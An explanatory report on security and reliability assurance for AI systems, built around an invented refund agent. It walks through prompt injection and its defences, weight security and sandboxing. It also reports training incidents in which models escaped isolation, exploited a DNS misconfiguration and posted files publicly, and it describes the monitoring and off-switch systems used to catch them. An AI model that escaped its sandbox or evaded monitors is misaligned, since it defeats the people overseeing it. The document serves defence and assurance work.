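# Cybersecurity and Reliability Practices in the Assurance of AI Systems

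## What does it mean to assure an AI system?

AI assurance is the work of giving people who did not build an AI system good grounds to believe stated claims about it. An insurer pricing a policy, or a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, can rarely inspect the system, so it relies on someone who gathers evidence, judges it by a stated method and reports the result. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term came from accountancy and spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. The department calls the goal "justified trust", meaning trust that rests on reliable evidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024.

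Buyers ask for assurance about many properties of an AI system, including fairness and privacy. Security (whether the system withstands attack) and reliability (whether it works dependably) come first, because buyers cannot rely on the other properties of a system that an outsider can hijack or that fails under heavy use.

### An example: the refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop lets an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) handle its customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order and issues a refund if the shop's written policy allows one. A software vendor built the agent on a language model it rents from a large AI developer. The vendor makes two claims to the shop.

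- The security claim: nobody can, by anything they write in an email, make the agent pay a refund that the policy forbids.
- The reliability claim: the agent settles at least 99 of every 100 genuine refund requests as the policy requires, within ten minutes, on quiet days and in the holiday rush.

### Claim, criteria, evidence, reviewer, user

Accountants have the most exact vocabulary for assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules they follow when they vouch for something other than past financial accounts. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires an assurance engagement to have a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, a written report, and at least three separate parties: the one responsible for the subject, the reviewer, and the people who will use the result.

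The subject of the assurance is the agent, and the claim is what the vendor asserts about it. A reviewer looks for misstatement, which is any difference between what the vendor reports and what a proper measurement would give, including honest mistakes and omissions. For example, a vendor that reports 99.3 per cent accuracy but omits results from the holiday week has misstated its result, even if every figure it reports is correct.

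Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the claim. IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, which means that different reviewers who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. In IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and the two could reach different verdicts on the same service. "The agent behaves responsibly" is too vague to be a criterion, but reviewers could検 consistently apply "The agent refunds in full any item that the customer returns unused within 30 days". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". This is a difficulty for AI because, as the UK government acknowledges, technical standards for AI systems and for the people who assure them are still developing.

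Evidence needs both quantity and quality, and more of one does not make up for too little of the other. Ten thousand test emails are poor evidence about the security claim if they are all polite and all written by the vendor's staff. The amount of evidence also determines how strong a conclusion the reviewer can report. With "reasonable" assurance, the reviewer states an opinion that the claim holds. With "limited" assurance, the reviewer has done less work and states only whether anything they found suggests that the claim is wrong. IAASB does not accept a shortage of evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels for leading AI developers. Some developers present their evidence as an assurance case, which is a structured argument from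 evidence to claim.

The reviewer cannot be the party responsible for the system, the party that commissions the review, or one of its intended users. The vendor may use the report, but someone else must also rely on it. Consulting does not meet the definition, even when the consultant is an expert.

### Who does the checking

ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, define a check more broadly, to include a company's checks on itself. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) divides checks into three classes. A first-party check comes from the product's provider, a second-party check from someone with a user's interest in the product, and a third-party check from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

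The class of a check depends on who controls it. If the vendor hires a consultant and directs the work, the check is still first-party. If the shop hires a security firm to test the agent under the shop's control, the check is second-party. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection law can also count as second-party because they represent users.

Each position has drawbacks. The vendor's engineers can see everything, but they have a launch date to meet. The shop knows its customers and its policy but cannot see inside the model. An outside reviewer has less reason to flatter the product but depends on others for access. The UK government reports that assurance firms have named lack of access to information as a barrier. Their clients may withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality or because they fear weakening their own security. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party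 assessments at the largest AI developers rely on public information and public products.

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another party's control or authority, but a reviewer who needs the client's fee next year can meet that definition on paper. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between industry jobs and audit jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine.

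### Four kinds of review

Reviews differ in what the reviewer does, as well as in who the reviewer is. People use the names for these kinds of review loosely, so it helps to define them.

| Review | What the reviewer does | What the shop might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures or describes a property of a model, a system or an organisation | The agent settled 991 of 1,000 sample requests correctly |
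| Red teaming | Plays the adversary and tries to make the system fail | The 212th trick email won a forbidden refund |
| Audit | Compares claims, safeguards or conduct with stated criteria and reports a conclusion | The vendor tested every new version before release, except for two in May |
| Certification | Attests formally, usually as an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a standard | The vendor holds a current certificate for the way it manages security |

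These activities overlap, since an auditor may run evaluations and a certifier normally relies on an audit, but they establish different things. The red team's success shows that the security claim is false, but it gives the shop almost no information about how often an ordinary customer gets the wrong answer. The audit shows whether the vendor followed its testing rule, but the rule itself may be poor. An audit in ISO/IEC's sense also needs requirements that are set before the work begins, whereas red teamers often do their best work when they depart from the plan.

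Certification causes the most confusion. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), briefly defines it as "third-party attestation". ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone; separate bodies issue the certificates. In accreditation, an authority confirms that certifiers and testing laboratories are competent and impartial. In September 2025 the UK government found that the quality of existing certificates of competence in AI assurance was hard to judge, and that no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation service issued any of them. It also considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use, but decided that the market was not ready. Because best practice is still changing, a certificate can become outdated, and it may also suggest that experts agree when they do not.

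The distinction between verification and validation also applies to all four. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. The shop wants to know how the agent will behave in December, but most of the evidence it can get describes how the agent behaved in June.

### Security and reliability

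Security is the protection of the AI system, the infrastructure around it and its users' data against unauthorised access, theft, manipulation or disruption, to follow the definition that Brundage and colleagues use. Engineers usually divide it into three properties that have to survive an adversary:

- confidentiality: one customer cannot get the agent to reveal another's address;
- integrity: an email cannot rewrite the refund rules;
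- availability: customers can reach the agent when they need it, even if someone is trying to block them.

Reliability means that a system works correctly and consistently, both under the conditions its designers expected and under unusual ones, such as garbled messages or a slow order database.

Cybersecurity and reliability are both concerned with availability. Suppose 50,000 emails arrive in an hour and the agent stops replying. An attacker may have sent them to knock the service out, or customers may be writing about a popular kettle that has started to leak. In both cases customers get no reply, and spare capacity helps.

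Reliability and security differ in who chooses the inputs. Suppose one honest email in 10,000 happens to contain wording that makes the agent overpay. At 1,000 emails a day, the shop loses money about once every ten days and may never notice. A fraudster who discovers the wording can send it a thousand times in an afternoon, even though the error rate on honest mail hasn't changed. Attackers can also defeat backup checks. If two checks each let through one bad refund in 100, and they err independently, only one in 10,000 gets past both. That calculation fails against an attacker, who can rewrite his message until it passes both checks. An average over expected inputs can therefore support a reliability claim, but a security claim depends on the worst input that a determined person can find.

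Security and reliability can also conflict. A rule that freezes every suspicious refund supports the vendor's security claim, but on a busy day it may make the ten-minute claim false.

### What can fail

The model is only one part of an AI system. Most of the parts can fail with or without an attacker.

| Part | With an attacker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, the examples the model learned from | Someone plants examples that teach it a secret trigger phrase | Old emails teach it last year's policy |
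| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | A thief copies them and rehearses attacks in private | A faulty conversion of the file changes the answers |
| Serving software, which runs the model and carries messages | An intruder reads customers' mail | A crash and restart pays a refund twice |
| Instructions, the standing text that sets the agent's task | Text hidden in an email overrides them, an attack called prompt injection | Two rules contradict each other |
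| Tools, here order lookup and payment | A stolen password lets an outsider issue refunds directly | The lookup fails and the agent guesses |
| Staff | A caller talks an employee into raising the refund limit | A tired supervisor approves everything |
| Suppliers | Someone tampers with a software update | The developer withdraws the model at short notice |

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one row and draw a conclusion about the whole table. They add that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's leading model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model.

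### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over whole

Much of that table covers ordinary software and office routines, and familiar methods work on them. Engineers review code and restrict access, and penetration testers try, with permission, to break in. These methods work less well on the model itself.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the agent may reply differently to the same email each time. This makes a passed test weaker evidence than it would be for a payroll program. Suppose the agent mishandles a particular message one time in twenty. A single test of that message will pass 95 per cent of the time, and ten tests in a row will all pass about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

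No one wrote the agent's behaviour down, either. Programmers specify payment code, so a reviewer can compare the code with its specification or even prove mathematically that the two agree. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists such proof, called formal verification, among the techniques of AI assurance. The vendor could use it to show that the payment tool never refunds more than the price of the order, but not that the agent recognises an honest complaint. The model learned that skill from examples, and there is no specification of an honest complaint to check it against.

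AI systems also change quickly. The developer updates the model, the vendor edits the instructions, and customers write about new products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and expire automatically when one stops holding. Ordinary software also changes often, but an engineer can usually trace which functions an edit touches, whereas retraining a model can shift its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to alter.

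### Caught and missed failures

A review can follow the rules and still not work. Even accountants have no settled way to measure whether reviews work, and the IAASB acknowledges that no definition of audit quality is universally recognized. A test based on outcomes is more useful here, and by that test a review catches a failure when the reviewers report a real, serious fault in time for someone to act.

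To report a fault, the reviewers have to tell someone who can do something about it, so a private note does not count. The fault is real if others can reproduce it or find it in the records. It is serious if it would change the decision of a person relying on the claim. A way to obtain forbidden refunds would meet that test, but a misspelt greeting would not. "In time" means before the harm, or at least early enough to prevent most of it.

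A missed failure is a serious fault that was present or foreseeable at the time of the review but that the reviewers did not report. A fault is foreseeable if a competent reviewer could have expected it from what the field knew then.

The nearest idea in accountancy is the IAASB's narrower "engagement risk", the risk that a reviewer gives an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially misstated. Suppose the shop commissions a review of the reliability claim alone, the agent passes, and a fraudster then empties the refund account with trick emails. The reviewer's conclusion was sound, but the shop thought it had bought protection. Brundage and colleagues use the auditors' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to do. Under the definition above, the trick emails count as a missed failure.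 That is hard on the reviewer, but the count is meant to measure how much protection people got, not who was to blame.

If the reviewers report the flaw in March, they have caught it, even if the vendor ignores the report until the money is lost in June. If a model update in April creates a flaw that nobody could have foreseen in March, the reviewers have neither caught nor missed it. A report that arrives after the money is lost counts as late.

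## Which security practices protect an AI system?

Security engineers protect an AI system one asset at a time, because different attackers want different parts of it. A foreign intelligence service may want the weights of the model underneath the refund agent, while a fraudster wants £400. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on the learned parts of a system. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use these names, among others:

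- data poisoning: someone corrupts the examples a model learns from, such as the shop's old emails;
- evasion: someone alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it, such as a doctored photo of a "broken" kettle;
- privacy breach: someone extracts information about the training data or the model;
- abuse: someone turns a working system to their own ends, as the trick email does.

Attackers also steal passwords and files in the ordinary way, and most of the defences for weights come from ordinary security work.

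### Weights and code

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on rented machines and remove its refusals with further training, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Neither the shop nor its vendor holds the weights of a rented model, so both rely on the developer to protect them.

The protection an AI system needs depends on who is trying to attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, therefore grades defences by the attacker they should stop.

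| Security level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy openings |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state services |
| SL5 | The same services when the target is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a RAND report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. The report lists 38 distinct ways to get to the weights and estimates which classes of attacker could manage each. Reviewers can use the report's security levels as criteria, since "SL3" is far more exact than "strong security". But a claim to SL5 is hard to test directly because no hired team has a state's resources.

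RAND later extended the scheme to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which it found harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, has proposed a national effort to reach the top level (SL5) in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The most detailed follow-up comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit formed in 2025 that works with security staff from leading AI developers. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so that a developer could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

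To limit access, a developer gives each employee only the permissions the job needs, removes them when the job ends, and requires two people for the most sensitive operations. These limits are hard to enforce, and the 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines, including laptops. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five grades, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each successive grade. They doubt that private vetting is enough at SL5 and ask whether governments must help. Access limits also don't stop an employee who needs the access from misusing it.

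Encryption protects a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the host computer can then read them from memory. Hardware-protected computing, which engineers call confidential computing, closes part of this gap:

1. The AI chip carries a secret key from the factory.
2. When it starts, it measures the software loaded on it and signs the measurement with that key.
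3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved list.
4. If they match, the server releases the key to the weights, and the chip decrypts them inside its own protected memory.

Current chips provide only partial protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on protected functions in the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks on the hardware. They also describe composition attacks, in which an intruder combines individually permitted operations to extract data. One possible defense is to run only fixed bundles of operations that engineers have checked together.

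A limit on outbound data is meant for cases where the other defences have failed. It suits model weights because they are much larger than most secrets. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits). Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief needs a little over two hours to copy them. If the hardware physically cannot send more than one megabit a second, the copying takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice. Thiergart and colleagues put such a cap around "weight enclaves", the small areas where computers can reach the weights directly. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

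The cap has two drawbacks. It may make training across several sites impractical, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It also works poorly for a busy public service. One that sends out a million word fragments a second, at four bytes each, needs a cap so high that a thief could leak the whole terabyte in under three days if he could disguise it as replies. The draft is mainly for developers whose models do research inside the company, where less data has to leave. No cap stops someone from remembering a training method and using it elsewhere, or from training an imitation on the model's answers.

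### Data and suppliers

Most of the refund agent comes from outside its vendor: a rented model, a few dozen software libraries, and thousands of old emails from the shop. Any of these could already be compromised when the vendor receives it.

The basic practice for securing training data is to keep a provenance record of where each batch came from, who collected it, and how it has been changed since. If a source later turns out to be corrupt, the vendor can use the record to find the models trained on its data. The record does not protect against a batch that was already bad when it left its recorded source.

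Engineers therefore check the data itself for signs of poisoning, such as near-identical examples, labels that contradict the rest, and odd phrases that always appear with the same outcome. Suppose a dishonest contractor slips in 200 emails that contain an unusual phrase and marks every one "refund approved". A search for phrases that predict approval too well might find them. If nobody finds them, the trained model can pass every test that doesn't include the phrase. Thiergart and colleagues recommend holding all outside data in an isolated area until it has passed automated checks and human review, but they concede that the best current methods are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

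Software libraries carry a similar risk. An attacker can publish a tampered release of a popular package, as in the compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. Any system that automatically installs the newest release then installs the attacker's code. To avoid this, engineers pin their dependencies, which means recording the exact version of every library together with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered at all. The installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. Pinning gives the vendor time to hear about a bad release before adopting it. It does not help if the pinned version was already bad, and a vendor that never updates its pins will miss security fixes.

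For years, many engineers saved models in Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that a computer runs as it opens the file. Opening a model downloaded from a stranger may therefore run malicious code. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout. They do not protect against a poisoned model, whose harmful behavior comes from the numbers themselves.

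A signature lets the user detect whether someone has swapped or altered the model on its way to them. The publisher computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If both checks pass, the user knows that the holder of the private key signed this list and that the files have not changed since.

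The user learns nothing more from the signature. It will be valid even if the developer unknowingly trained the model on the contractor's 200 emails, or if a thief signed the model with a stolen private key. A reviewer who reads "all models are signed" should ask who holds the key and whether anyone tested the models before signing them. Signatures on model files also don't help customers who rent access to a model. The refund vendor never receives the file, so it has to trust the developer to run the version named in the contract.

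A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists each library, model and dataset in a product, along with its version. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the vendor can search the inventory and learn within minutes whether the refund agent contains that library. Without an inventory, engineers may spend days looking. An inventory does not fix flaws, and it becomes outdated unless the vendor regenerates it with each release.

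### The running application

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its orders and its reading matter through the same channel. In general terms:

1. The vendor's software assembles one long text: the standing instructions, the customer's email, and whatever the tools have returned.
2. The model reads it all as a single sequence. Training has taught it to give the standing instructions more weight, but this is a habit, and no mechanism enforces it.
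3. An attacker has placed words in the email that resemble an instruction.
4. The model sometimes treats them as one, and asks for an action the attacker wants.
5. The surrounding software carries out the action with the agent's permissions, which the attacker himself does not have.

Web developers solved an older problem of this kind, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and other text. Engineers can train a model to resist such attacks, but they cannot prove that it always will, so they also limit the damage an attack can do if it succeeds.

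A fraudster who bought a £40 kettle in January might email the shop in June to complain about it. He adds a fake notice below the complaint, in white text on a white background, that appears to come from the accounts department. It says that the return has arrived and that the agent should pay £400 to a new card. The vendor can make this fraud harder in several ways.

An **input filter** strips out text that a human reader could not see and uses a classifier to score the rest for wording that resembles a command. This removes the white lettering, but the fraudster can put the notice in plain view and reword it until it passes, so the filter only delays him. The filter is more useful if the vendor also blocks a sender after three rejections.

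**Separation of trusted and untrusted input.** The vendor can split the agent in two. One model reads the email but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with an order number, a reason chosen from a list of eight, and a yes or no for "says the item has been returned". A second model, or plain code, decides what to do using the form and never receives the email. The form has no field for the fake notice or the £400, so neither gets passed on. The fraudster can still make the first model fill in the form incorrectly. Customers with unusual problems that don't fit the form also have to wait for a person.

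**Least privilege** means giving each part of a system only the powers its task requires. The refund tool can accept just an order number, without an amount or a card number. It can then look up the price and the original card, confirm that the warehouse has scanned the returned item within the allowed period, and refuse a second refund on the same order. Even if the fraudster controls the model completely, he cannot get £400 or redirect the money. The tool would also refuse the refund for the January kettle because of its date. A daily ceiling of £2,000 on all automatic refunds would limit the loss from a mistake nobody anticipated. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so formal verification works on them.

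**Approval for costly actions.** Some refunds fall outside the rules for good reasons, and a member of staff can decide those. The employee's screen should show the order and warehouse records directly, not only the agent's summary, which the fraudster's words may have shaped. Approval also takes time. If 5 per cent of 1,000 daily emails need three minutes each, someone spends two and a half hours a day on them. People who approve hundreds of routine requests also stop reading closely.

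An **output filter** checks each reply for other customers' addresses, unfamiliar web links and promises of money before the system sends it. This matters when the fraudster uses the trick to get data instead of a refund. The filter can recognise an address in its normal form but may miss one that the model has spelt backwards or translated.

With all of these practices in place, the fraudster's best option may be to send the warehouse an old kettle in a new box, a type of fraud that predates AI agents.

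Flaws in the software that implements these obstacles can make them fail. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two conventional software flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other security measures. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A review that tested only the model, or only the surrounding software, could easily have missed the combination.

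### Containment and response

Some agents need much wider powers than the refund agent. A coding agent runs commands that nobody has read in advance, and a model in training may try thousands of actions an hour. Engineers confine such agents and monitor what they do.

A sandbox is usually the innermost boundary. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the one around Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent can change files in the project folder but not outside it, and it has no network access. It can read much of the rest of the computer, because programming tools need files from all over the machine, so it can also read any passwords in those files. OpenAI also notes that the agent could alter a formatting tool stored in the project. When the programmer next saves a file, the editor may run the altered tool outside the sandbox, with the programmer's full permissions.

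A virtual machine adds stronger isolation around the sandbox. It emulates a whole computer, so a program that escapes its sandbox is still inside the virtual machine and has to escape that too. A network perimeter surrounds the entire cluster of machines and blocks traffic to the internet, regardless of what has happened inside.

OpenAI uses all three in training. It rebuilt its research systems after July 2026, when a research model broke out of isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, explains the new arrangement. It is the company's account of its own safeguards, so it counts as a first-party claim. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI combines four kinds of protection:

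- alignment, meaning training that makes the model behave as its developers intend;
- security and isolation, which restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach;
- blocking safeguards, which judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones;
- monitoring and response.

OpenAI changes the balance of its safeguards as a model moves towards release. During research it does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. When employees start using the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. It also expects staff who use Codex to switch on an automatic reviewer that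 sends risky actions back to them. The most capable models also undergo outside testing before public release. After release, isolation offers much less protection, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and investigators who look for misuse across many accounts.

OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own security boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and messages between supposedly isolated tasks. These findings are good evidence that the tests were serious, but also a reason to doubt that a boundary is secure merely because it has several layers.

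Monitoring has to catch whatever other safeguards miss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with checks that need little computation and moves to more thorough ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the steps. Small classifiers first scan the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and serious cases go to people.

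OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes the first scan, to measure what the scan misses. If 100 of a million cleared sessions are bad, the sample should contain about five of them, enough to show that the classifiers have a blind spot. The riskiest activity, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the most capable models, skips the first scan and goes straight to the reviewer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

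When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about the incident when they built the system.

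The second result came from a live failure and is more informative. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to reach a decision and stop the job.

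In November OpenAI introduced a central off switch called Control Room, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes. Each research job gets an identity number. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop the job, staff or a monitoring system cancels the number, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. The switch does not depend on the researchers' own programs, which change constantly. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, but in September most of the delay came before that order. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

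Investigators need reliable logs after an incident, but a capable agent or a human intruder may try to delete them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 therefore recommend write-once storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. The refund vendor can do the same on a small scale by recording every email, tool request and payment in an account that the agent can add to but not edit. The log will contain customers' addresses, so the vendor has to protect it as well.

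Outsiders often find flaws first, and a disclosure programme gives them somewhere to report what they find. The company publishes an address, promises not to sue people who test in good faith, and states how quickly it will reply. Some companies pay for valid reports. Outsiders choose whether to look and what to look for, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a system is secure.

Companies also disclose problems to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI published rules for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six previously undisclosed incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one incident, agents that had trouble sharing files put them on the public internet. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but an internal safety group settles disagreements, so the company still decides what outsiders learn.

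An incident plan for the refund vendor can fit on two pages. Someone on duty cancels the agent's payment password, which stops the losses without shutting down order enquiries. Engineers preserve the log before they change anything, find every refund that matches the pattern, and return to the last version they trust. They tell the shop, and also the model's developer if the model caused the incident. A reviewer can check this plan by asking for a rehearsal, preferably on a weekend, and timing how long it takes to stop the agent from paying anyone.

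## Which practices keep an AI system reliable?

Even with no fraudster about, the refund agent can let a customer down in three ways. It may not reply at all. It may reply with the wrong decision. Or it may refuse on Tuesday a refund that it would have granted on Monday, although the order and the policy are the same. People call all of these reliability problems, but each needs its own measure:

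- availability: the service is up and replies in time;
- accuracy: the decisions are right;
- consistency: the agent treats the same request the same way from one run to the next.

An agent can do well on one measure of reliability and badly on another. In 2025, ChatGPT and Claude both stayed available during periods when their answers got worse. Similarly, an agent that refuses every refund is consistent, but it makes the wrong decision whenever a customer is owed one.

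### Keeping the service up

Google's engineers developed many of the methods for keeping large online services available, under the name site reliability engineering. These methods start with a service-level objective, which Google staff define in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* as a performance target for a service. The target also sets an error budget, the amount of failure the engineers will accept. Over thirty days, a target of 99 per cent availability allows 7.2 hours of downtime, 99.9 per cent allows 43.2 minutes, and 99.99 per cent allows just over four minutes.

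Engineers do not aim for 100 per cent reliability. According to O'Reilly's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, extreme reliability raises costs and slows new features, while users rarely notice it because their own phones and networks fail more often. Engineers therefore treat the budget as downtime they can use. A team with most of its 43 minutes left can release changes quickly, but once it has used them up, it stops adding features and works on stability.

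The budget also helps a team choose between repairs. Google's *Implementing SLOs* uses it to compare automating the return to an earlier version with keeping a second copy of the database. Suppose bad releases use up 25 minutes of the refund agent's budget each month, which automation would cut to five, and database crashes use up six minutes, which a second copy would cut to one. Automation would save 20 minutes and the copy would save five, so the vendor should automate first unless automation costs over four times as much as the copy.

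The vendor's reliability claim also works as a service-level objective. If the agent receives 300 refund requests a day by email, it handles 9,000 in 30 days, and the 99 per cent target allows 90 failures, counting both late replies and wrong decisions. But 90 failures in one December afternoon would stay within the monthly limit and still break a promise that covers the holiday rush, so the vendor needs a separate target for its busiest hours.

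An agent that relies on several services is less available than any of them. If it needs an order database, a payment system and a rented model, each up 99.9 per cent of the time and failing independently, all three are up together 99.7 per cent of the time (0.999³), which leaves about 130 minutes of downtime a month. Redundancy raises availability. If two models from different developers are each up 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01 per cent of the time. Their failures aren't independent if both models run in the same data centre, or if the vendor sends all requests to them through one overloaded server.

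The software switches to a fallback model when the main one stops replying. The fallback may be less accurate, because the vendor wrote and tested its instructions on the main model. A careful vendor runs the same tests on both and limits what the fallback can do. For example, the fallback might answer questions about deliveries but put refunds in a queue. Retries can also cause errors. If the payment system issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and pay the customer twice. To prevent this, engineers attach a unique number to each refund, and the payment system ignores any request whose number it has already processed.

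Most changes to an agent are deliberate, and a staged release limits the damage from a bad one:

1. The new version passes the vendor's tests.
2. It reads live emails alongside the old version, but the software only records its decisions and pays nothing. Staff look at the cases where the two versions disagree.
3. It handles 5 per cent of real requests, then 25 per cent, then all of them, with a pause at each stage.
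4. If errors or complaints rise, the vendor rolls back to the old version.

At 300 requests a day, the 5 per cent stage covers only 15. An error rate of 1 per cent would produce about one mistake a week and a rate of 3 per cent about three, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A small shop therefore needs longer stages than a company with millions of users. The vendor can roll back only if it has kept the old model, instructions and tools as a set, and a developer may withdraw a rented model before the vendor wants to return to it. Rolling back also does not recover money that the agent has already paid out.

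### Why average accuracy misleads

A single accuracy figure gives the shop a poor idea of how often things will go wrong. If the agent decides a certain kind of request correctly with probability p, and runs are independent, then each additional run multiplies the chance that all runs succeed by p. The chance that all k runs succeed is therefore pᵏ.

If eight customers return the same faulty kettle in the same circumstances, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of deciding all eight cases correctly.

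The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one request, such as finding the order, reading the date, checking the warehouse scan and working out whether a discount applied. If a request takes twenty steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes all twenty correctly only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 99 per cent of requests, it can make no more than about one mistake in every 2,000 steps. If an agent with the original 99 per cent rate notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99.5 per cent per step and it completes 90 per cent of requests.

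Researchers measure repeated success with a score called pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over many tasks. The older score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers run it n times, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

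pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, 28 of the 45 pairs contain two successes, so the estimated chance that two runs both succeed is 62 per cent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the version that works. The shop's customers get one decision each, so pass^k is the better guide for the refund agent.

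In practice, errors are rarely independent. Suppose two agents each average 90 per cent accuracy. The first has a 90 per cent chance of success on every request. The second always succeeds on nine kinds of request in ten and always fails on the tenth, such as gift returns. If each request is run eight times, the first agent gets all eight right for 43 per cent of requests and the second for 90 per cent. Retrying never helps with gift returns, but the second agent is much easier to manage because the vendor can identify those requests and send them to a person.

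Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how much errors cluster. They wrote 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and office support, many of them much like the refund agent's work. In each task, an AI model talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a private copy of a database. A program then checks that the database contains every required change and no others. Each model tried each task 20 times.

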